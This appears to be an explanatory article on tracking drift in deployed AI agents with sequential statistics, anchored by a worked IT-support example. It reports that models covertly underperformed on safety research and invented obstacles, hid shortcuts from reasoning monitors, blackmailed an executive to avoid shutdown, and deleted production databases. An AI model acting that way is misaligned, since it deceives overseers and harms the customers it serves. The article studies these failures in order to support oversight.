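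The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

In the formula above, METR's agreement depends mostly on s being small. That is a good reason to think the risk is low today, but a poor basis for assuming that the next version will be safe, because developers are working hard to make models more capable. An operator who finds no severe events should ask whether the system was unwilling to cause them or merely unable to, since only unwillingness is evidence about its values.

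Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* put the risk of sabotage by its models at "very low but not negligible". In August the company raised its rating to low, this time for the risk from misalignment, and cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz would have been inclined to call it medium. These labels have no numerical definitions, so nobody can calculate the size of the increase. The higher rating still shows that a handful of severe incidents can change an assessment supported by a long record of good behaviour.

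### A drop in effort on safety research

Anthropic left one kind of reversible harm, diffuse sandbagging, out of its argument about repeated attempts. In diffuse sandbagging, a model quietly puts less effort into a large body of work, such as research on AI safety, and any single piece of poor work looks like an ordinary failure. Anthropic argues separately that people could catch sandbagging and that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz agrees that deliberate sandbagging would probably be discovered over time, but he is less sure about models that simply lack motivation, a problem he thinks clearly exists to some extent already.

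OpenAI has since measured something similar in one of its own models, GPT-6 Astra, which had looked better behaved than its predecessor at release. OpenAI reported a test of whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what they were authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also reported in its safety overview that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions.

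In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI then reported that Astra had been doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items with the safety description and about 16% with the capability description. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

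A difference in difficulty cannot easily explain the result, because the tasks were matched. The earlier model showed no gap, so the result is evidence of a change between versions as well as a quirk of one model. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

An overall average would have been almost useless here. Suppose safety research makes up 1% of a model's work and its completion rate on everything else stays at 16%. A fall to 10% on safety research lowers the overall rate to 15.94%, and an operator would need about 5.8 million graded items from each version to detect the change. Comparing the 10% and 16% rates directly would take about 490 items under each description. The true number would be somewhat higher, since items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

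The operator has to suspect a difference before choosing which descriptions to compare. It is sensible to start with work where a change in values would matter most, such as work that affects the system's own oversight. Each task should have two versions that differ only in the feature of interest, and both model versions should attempt all of them. The operator should then track how the gap in behaviour between the two task versions changes from one model version to the other.

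A model that refuses openly and one that pretends to try could have the same completion rate. The drop in completion was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The operator should record open refusals separately, because people can respond to a refusal they know about.

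### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

A score can also improve because the model has stopped revealing what the score counts. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which developers meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally also penalised the written reasoning where it often discussed them. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

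Counting shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning would have shown a large improvement. Part of that improvement came from the model writing less about its shortcuts, which would have looked the same in the count as taking fewer of them. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The operator made a comparable mistake in the earlier example of an update that lowered detection recall, but in Google's case the training itself changed the evidence. The remedy is to grade the work without the model's account of it. For a coding task, the grader could check whether the program solves the general problem or only passes the supplied tests. Before comparing two versions, an operator should also check whether the update rewarded the model for changing the signal the grader uses. If it did, the operator needs to confirm any better score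 with a measure that was not used in training.

Hiding shortcuts may matter more than taking them. A shortcut in a program is usually a low-stakes failure if someone can find and fix it, but it takes longer to find if the system doesn't mention it. A system that starts hiding shortcuts more often will therefore make more decisions before someone corrects it, even if it takes fewer shortcuts.

### Training on the test

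*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes a different problem, found in experiments on older Claude models that misbehaved on a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score there but not its results on separate audits of its behaviour. Training it to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although this training looked quite different from the test. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well also helped.

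The direct training seems to have taught the models what to do in one kind of situation. An operator who saw only the test score could not have distinguished this from a broader improvement. The audits revealed the difference because they used cases unlike those the models had been trained on.

In 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email and let it discover that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Palat reports in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?* that the model turned to blackmail in up to 96% of relevant scenarios. Anthropic now says that newer models no longer do this at all, and that demonstrations of good conduct were not enough to remove the behaviour. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models in new situations and found four more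 kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These results don't mean that the earlier fix failed, but they show that a score of zero for blackmail leaves many other kinds of failure unmeasured.

Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to Anthropic, calling a new model safer only means that it did better on tests somebody designed. The company also warned that a model may handle the first message of a conversation well and respond badly by the fifth. An average over single questions would miss that failure, however many questions it included.

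Mowshowitz argues, in discussing Anthropic's list of eight routes to catastrophe, that a company's success with eight dangers is much better evidence about a ninth if it did not prepare for those eight in particular. The same applies to tracking drift. Developers who see the results on old scenarios will tend to fix those cases first, so an operator should keep some scenarios out of training entirely and write new ones from time to time. A score on a new scenario means little by itself because there is no earlier score to compare it with. An operator who has saved the baseline version can run it on the new scenarios too and compare the two versions on situations that neither was trained to handle.

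## Running both measurements in one tracking programme

A hypothetical company runs IT support for several thousand businesses. Its AI agent handles 2 million episodes a week, answering questions, resetting passwords, changing settings, and moving, deleting and sharing files. The company updates the agent every Monday and saves each version.

A wrong answer about a printer is low-stakes because it wastes about five minutes of someone's time. A bad change to a customer's files is also low-stakes while a backup can reverse it, and the company keeps backups for 30 days. Permanently losing customer data, or disclosing it to someone with no right to see it, is high-stakes. So is bad advice that causes permanent loss, such as telling someone to wipe a laptop that holds the only copy of a customer's files.

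| Failure | Metric | Sample | Baseline | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (low-stakes) | Error rate | 2,000 random episodes a week | 4% at release | Cumulative sum above 1.75 points | Check the grader, rerun the release version, then undo the update |
| Bad changes that a backup can reverse (low-stakes while backups last) | Number of restores, and days until someone noticed | Every restore | 2,000 a week, all noticed within 30 days | Cumulative sum of restores, or any failed restore | Restore the files and undo the update; treat a failed restore as a severe event |
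| Permanent loss or disclosure of customer data (high-stakes), near misses | Episodes between near misses | All 2 million episodes | One per 500,000 episodes | Four within 500,000 episodes | Remove permission to delete and share, then compare versions |
| Permanent loss or disclosure of customer data (high-stakes), severe events | Confirmed events, and the upper limit on their rate | All 2 million episodes | None | One confirmed event | Halt and investigate |

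The company fills in the last two columns before the first update. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects views from three workshops held by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly.

### The cost of looking every week

The simplest alarm would be a significance test run every Monday at the 5% level. If nothing ever changed, it would give 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year on average, with a 93% chance of at least one. After a few false alarms, staff may well stop taking the alarm seriously.

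Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a monitor that repeats a 5% test after every new observation. The monitor gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, and on 67% of such streams in a second dataset.

People who monitor vaccines have dealt with this for two decades. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, describes how an American network of health plans began checking every week whether new vaccines were causing rare harms. It used sequential tests, which account for repeated looks at the data. But the early version required investigators to choose in advance what size of increase to look for. For one new vaccine, it signalled a doubled risk when they tested for a doubling and no increase when they tested for a 20% rise. The statistician Martin Kulldorff then developed MaxSPRT, a version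 that estimates the increase from the data. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that MaxSPRT users calculate the alarm threshold before surveillance begins, from the number of looks they plan to make.

Li's own method tracks a number that behaves like a gambler's stake. The number starts at 1, and each observation multiplies it up or down at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. A gambler at fair odds has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 10. So if nothing has changed, an alarm set at 10 has at most a 10% chance of ever going off, no matter how often anyone checks it.

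Sequential methods can go wrong if old data change. According to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, most plans for spreading the false-alarm risk over a series of tests assume that the data behind earlier tests stay fixed. An operator who rescans old transcripts may find events that the original scan missed, as Anthropic did in August. The operator should then recalculate the chart from the beginning.

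### An alarm for the average

For wrong answers, the company uses a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses from week to week. With 2,000 graded episodes and a baseline of 4%, the weekly error rate has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. Each week, the company subtracts the 4% baseline and 0.22 points of slack from the error rate, then adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero if it falls below zero. The alarm goes off when the total passes 1.75 points, which is four standard errors.

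Weekly error rates of 4.5%, 4.3%, 4.8%, 4.7% and 4.8% would take the total to 0.28, 0.36, 0.94, 1.42 and 2.00 points, so the alarm would come in the fifth week. No single week would fail a two-sided 5% test, because failing requires a rate above 4.86%. The week when the total last rose above zero also gives a rough date for the change, and so suggests which version to restore.

With these settings, a false alarm occurs about once every 335 weeks, a little over six years. If the true rate rises to 4.4%, the alarm takes about eight weeks on average, compared with about 25 for a rule that uses one week of data at a time and has equally rare false alarms. If the rate jumps to 5.3%, the single-week rule is slightly faster, at 1.7 weeks against 2.2.

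*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compared a cumulative chart with a single-point chart on records of escalator faults and repairs. The cumulative chart would have given an alarm by the 16th observation, even when set to allow only one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The single-point chart gave no alarm, even when set to allow one false alarm in 50.

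Before undoing an update, the company has to rule out a change in the judge model that grades the answers. It can't freeze the judge if another firm runs it and may update it without notice. Li's solution is to keep a set of "anchors", old answers that people have already graded, and have the current judge regrade them at regular intervals. Updates to the agent can't affect those answers, so if their grades shift, the judge has changed.

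The anchors need to be regraded often. When Li simulated a harsher judge and used 50 anchors, regrading one every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one regraded every five items, it never made that error. If the anchor grades haven't changed, the company replays the week's tickets with the release version to check whether the tickets have become harder.

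### An alarm for near misses

Near misses are too rare for an ordinary control chart. Fang, Khoo and Lee (2013) explain in *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* that when faults occur only a few times per million, such charts give more false alarms, have meaningless limits and can't show an improvement. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average, which for the company's four near misses a week means 4 ± 6. The lower limit is therefore −2, so even a week with no near misses couldn't fall below it to show an improvement.

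The alternative is to chart the gap between events. Hospitals do this too. A team quoted in *The SQUIRE (Standards for QUality Improvement Reporting Excellence) guidelines* counted the days between bloodstream infections from catheters.

A single short gap between near misses is weak evidence, so the company adds up the gaps in groups of four. Four near misses normally take 2 million episodes. If a group takes fewer than 500,000, the alarm goes off. This would happen by chance about once a year.

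| Rule, with about one false alarm a year | Average time to an alarm if near misses rise from 4 to 13 a week |
|---|---|
| One gap shorter than 2,400 episodes | 5 weeks |
| Four gaps adding up to less than 500,000 episodes | 5 days |
| Nine or more near misses in a calendar week | 8 days |

The weekly count does nearly as well, but with the gap chart the company doesn't have to wait until the end of the week. Fang and colleagues cite comparisons in which cumulative charts of the gaps detected small or moderate increases faster than either gap rule in the table.

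### One confirmed severe event

In a week when the scan finds no severe events and its detection recall is 90%, the 95% upper limit on the severe-event rate is

3 / (0.9 × 2,000,000) ≈ 1.7 × 10^-6

At that rate, about three severe events would occur each week. A week with none is therefore still compatible with a rate that no customer would accept.

A target of at most a 1% chance of a severe event in a year of 104 million episodes means a rate of at most about 1 in 10 billion episodes, which is far too low to confirm by counting. But one confirmed event in the first six weeks would make it very unlikely that the agent meets the target, because an agent that met it would have only about a 0.1% chance of any severe event in that time.

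Averaging the event with the other episodes would hide this. One event in 2 million episodes raises the weekly failure rate by 0.00005 percentage points, and the upper limit rises only from 1.7 to 2.6 per million. Meanwhile, the agent handles another 12,000 episodes every hour, and whatever caused the event may still be there. Unlike a rate, the transcript can show the cause.

Google's engineers treat data loss the same way. Google's *Postmortem Culture* calls for a written investigation when users see a service degrade "beyond a certain threshold", but for data loss "of any kind". Google also advises teams to set these criteria before an incident. Otherwise, the people who want to keep the agent running would decide whether the event counts.

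The company should halt the agent by revoking its credentials, because an instruction to stop may not work. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. If the cause clearly lies in deleting and sharing, the company can halt only those actions. The halt should begin as soon as the scan flags a likely event, while a person confirms it, because a false alarm would then delay requests by only an hour or so.

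The investigators should search earlier transcripts for the same behaviour. The first possible cause to check is the latest update. In Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, new software triggered 37% of outages between 2010 and 2017 and new configurations another 31%, while changes in users' behaviour triggered 9%. Those outages were in ordinary software, so the figures are only a rough guide to AI agents.

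The company should give the agent its permissions back once it has found the cause and blocked it with something outside the model, or has restored a version that doesn't show the behaviour when investigators recreate the situation. Two weeks without an incident is not a reason to give them back, because the agent had no permission to delete files during that time.

### Week six

After the sixth update, the error rate falls from 4% to 3%, and customers get about 20,000 fewer wrong answers a week. A drop this large would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The scan finds no severe events, but near misses rise from the usual 4 to 13.

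If near misses occur independently and average 4 a week, the chance of 13 or more in a given week is about 3 in 10,000. The chance of at least one such week in a year is about 1.4%. The average of 4 is uncertain because it comes from only five earlier weeks, with 20 near misses in all. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the weekly chance to about 16 in 10,000, which is still small.

The increase could have a harmless explanation, and the company can check the likely ones within a day:

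- Customers may have made more risky requests. The agent normally has the chance to lose or disclose customer data in about 200,000 episodes a week. The logs show the same number in week six, so near misses have risen per risky episode too.
- The scan may have improved. Davis recalls that an older whooping-cough vaccine at first seemed to cause fewer seizures than its safer replacement, most likely because the health plans had got better at recording seizures over time. Here, though, the scan was already finding 90% of near misses, so perfect detection would only have raised 4 to 4.4.
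- One fault, such as a single customer's broken script, may have caused several near misses. A person reads all 13 and finds that they come from 11 customers.

With these explanations ruled out, the company should act on the near misses by taking version 6 off any task that involves deleting or sharing files. It doesn't know whether near misses predict severe events, but each of the 13 episodes ended harmlessly only because a permission check or a person stopped the attempt. To keep the yearly chance of a severe event at 1%, those safeguards can let through at most one attempt in about 21,000 at four attempts a week, and one in about 68,000 at 13. Nobody has tested them on nearly that many attempts.

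Going back to version 5 for everything would produce 20,000 extra wrong answers a week, which would waste about 1,700 hours at five minutes each. The company can avoid most of this by letting version 6 answer questions while version 5 handles deletion and sharing. If its software can't run two versions at once, it should restore version 5 and accept the wrong answers, because customers can recover from them.

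The lower error rate and the extra near misses may also have the same cause. An agent that has learned to act without asking first would resolve more tickets and attempt more deletions. The company should build the next update on version 5 until it knows more, because training from version 6 would carry any such habit forward.

To find out, it replays all 33 near-miss tickets from the six weeks on copies of the customers' systems, 150 times with each version. The 13 tickets from week six are on the list only because version 6 failed on them, so their results will be biased against that version. The other 20 are there because earlier versions failed on them. If version 6 does worse on those as well, how the tickets were selected can't explain the difference.

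### Dividing a limited budget

Suppose the company can spend $30,000 a week on testing.

| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scan every episode for severe events and near misses | 2 million at 1 cent | $20,000 |
| Replay risky tickets on the current and earlier versions | 10,000 at 50 cents | $5,000 |
| Have people read the transcripts that the scan flags | 200 at $10 | $2,000 |
| Grade random episodes for errors | 2,000 at $1 | $2,000 |
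| Regrade anchors, plant known events to measure recall, and test restores | | $1,000 |

Only about 7% of the money goes on grading for the average, because 2,000 episodes are enough to detect a change that matters. Doubling the sample would cost another $2,000 and reduce the standard error from 0.44 to 0.31 points. The same money would pay for 4,000 more replays of the tickets most likely to end in data loss. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe warned of the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Error rates and user ratings are the easiest data for an IT-support company to collect.

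With half the budget, the company could scan only the 200,000 episodes in which the agent could reach customer data or had a tool that could harm that data, for $2,000 instead of $20,000. It would have to identify these episodes from access logs that the agent can't alter, and it could miss some if it misunderstood what the agent can reach. Checking a random 100,000 of the remaining episodes would provide some protection, but even if that check found no severe events, there could still be about 60 a week among the 1.8 million episodes left out.

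Combining a cheap judge with an expensive one also saves money. In Li's experiments, the cheap judge cost an eighth as much per item. Running it on everything, sending 30% of items to the expensive judge as well, and regrading anchors cost about 64% as much as using the expensive judge throughout. A version that cost 21% as much missed most real declines in quality. Li also tried increasing the expensive judge's share as evidence of a problem grew, but this did no better than a fixed share for the faintest declines.

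The main risk is that the cheap judge will miss some kinds of failure. When quality fell on only one topic, in a way the cheap judge couldn't detect, a monitor that tracked topics separately caught the drop, but one that pooled all topics never did, even with 30% of items going to the expensive judge. The company could likewise chart each kind of request separately, but ten kinds would leave only 200 graded episodes for each, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Two or three broad groups would be a reasonable compromise.

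The vaccine network's weekly datasets contained only five to ten variables. Its researchers kept wanting more, but Davis found it important to resist because larger datasets would have made the weekly checks slower and more expensive. The company's weekly report could likewise include only the metrics in the first table, and separate studies could cover anything else.

### When backups expire sooner

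To save on storage, the company considers keeping backups for 7 days instead of 30. The agent makes about 2,000 bad changes to customers' files each week. Customers notice 95% of them within 7 days and the rest within 30. With 7-day backups, customers would notice about 100 of each week's bad changes only after the last good copy had been deleted.

The second row of the programme's table would then move from low-stakes to high-stakes, although the agent would be the same. Permanent losses would happen in 1 episode in 20,000, about 30 times the upper limit from a clean week. Each loss would be a severe event, so the agent would run for barely an hour or two between halts. The company would have to keep the longer retention period or take away the agent's permission to change files.

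The recovery period can also depend on how the agent performs an action. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's account of the PocketOS deletion. A customer who deleted a storage volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. The agent used the API, with a key that gave it access to the whole account. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API too. An operator's list of actions should therefore list each route separately, with its recovery period.

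A delay of 48 hours is enough for a missing production database, which people notice at once, but not for a file that nobody opens until the end of the month. The operator also needs to know that its backups work. When a coding agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, a site that runs courses, Amazon's cloud service restored it within 24 hours. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the owner then added more backups, protection against deletion and a daily restore test. Like shorter retention, a failed restore test should move the second row for the IT-support company to high-stakes until someone fixes the problem.

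### Questions for a claim of "no dangerous drift"

After week six, the company might announce that it has found no dangerous drift in 12 million episodes. A reviewer should ask the company five questions.

1. **Which class of failure does the claim cover?** The lower error rate is evidence about wrong answers only. The closest evidence about data loss is the number of near misses, which has more than tripled.
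2. **Which denominator does it use?** With no events found, the upper limit is 0.28 per million for all 12 million episodes, but 2.8 per million for the 1.2 million in which the agent could have lost or disclosed customer data. The company should give both.
3. **What is the detection recall?** The reviewer should ask how the company measured it, and whether the planted transcripts resembled version 6's own writing. If recall is really 45% instead of 90%, every upper limit doubles.
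4. **Which version does it describe?** The 12 million episodes come from six versions. Version 6 handled only 2 million of them, so its own upper limit is 1.7 per million, six times as high as the pooled figure.
5. **How strong is the bound?** One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Here the upper limit is about 17,000 times the company's target. It also can't rule out drift, because if the severe-event rate had risen from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million, the scan would still have found nothing in week six 17% of the time.

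The evidence shows only that, with 95% confidence, version 6 lost or disclosed customer data in fewer than 1.7 episodes per million during its week of ordinary use, and that its near misses rose from 4 to 13 a week.
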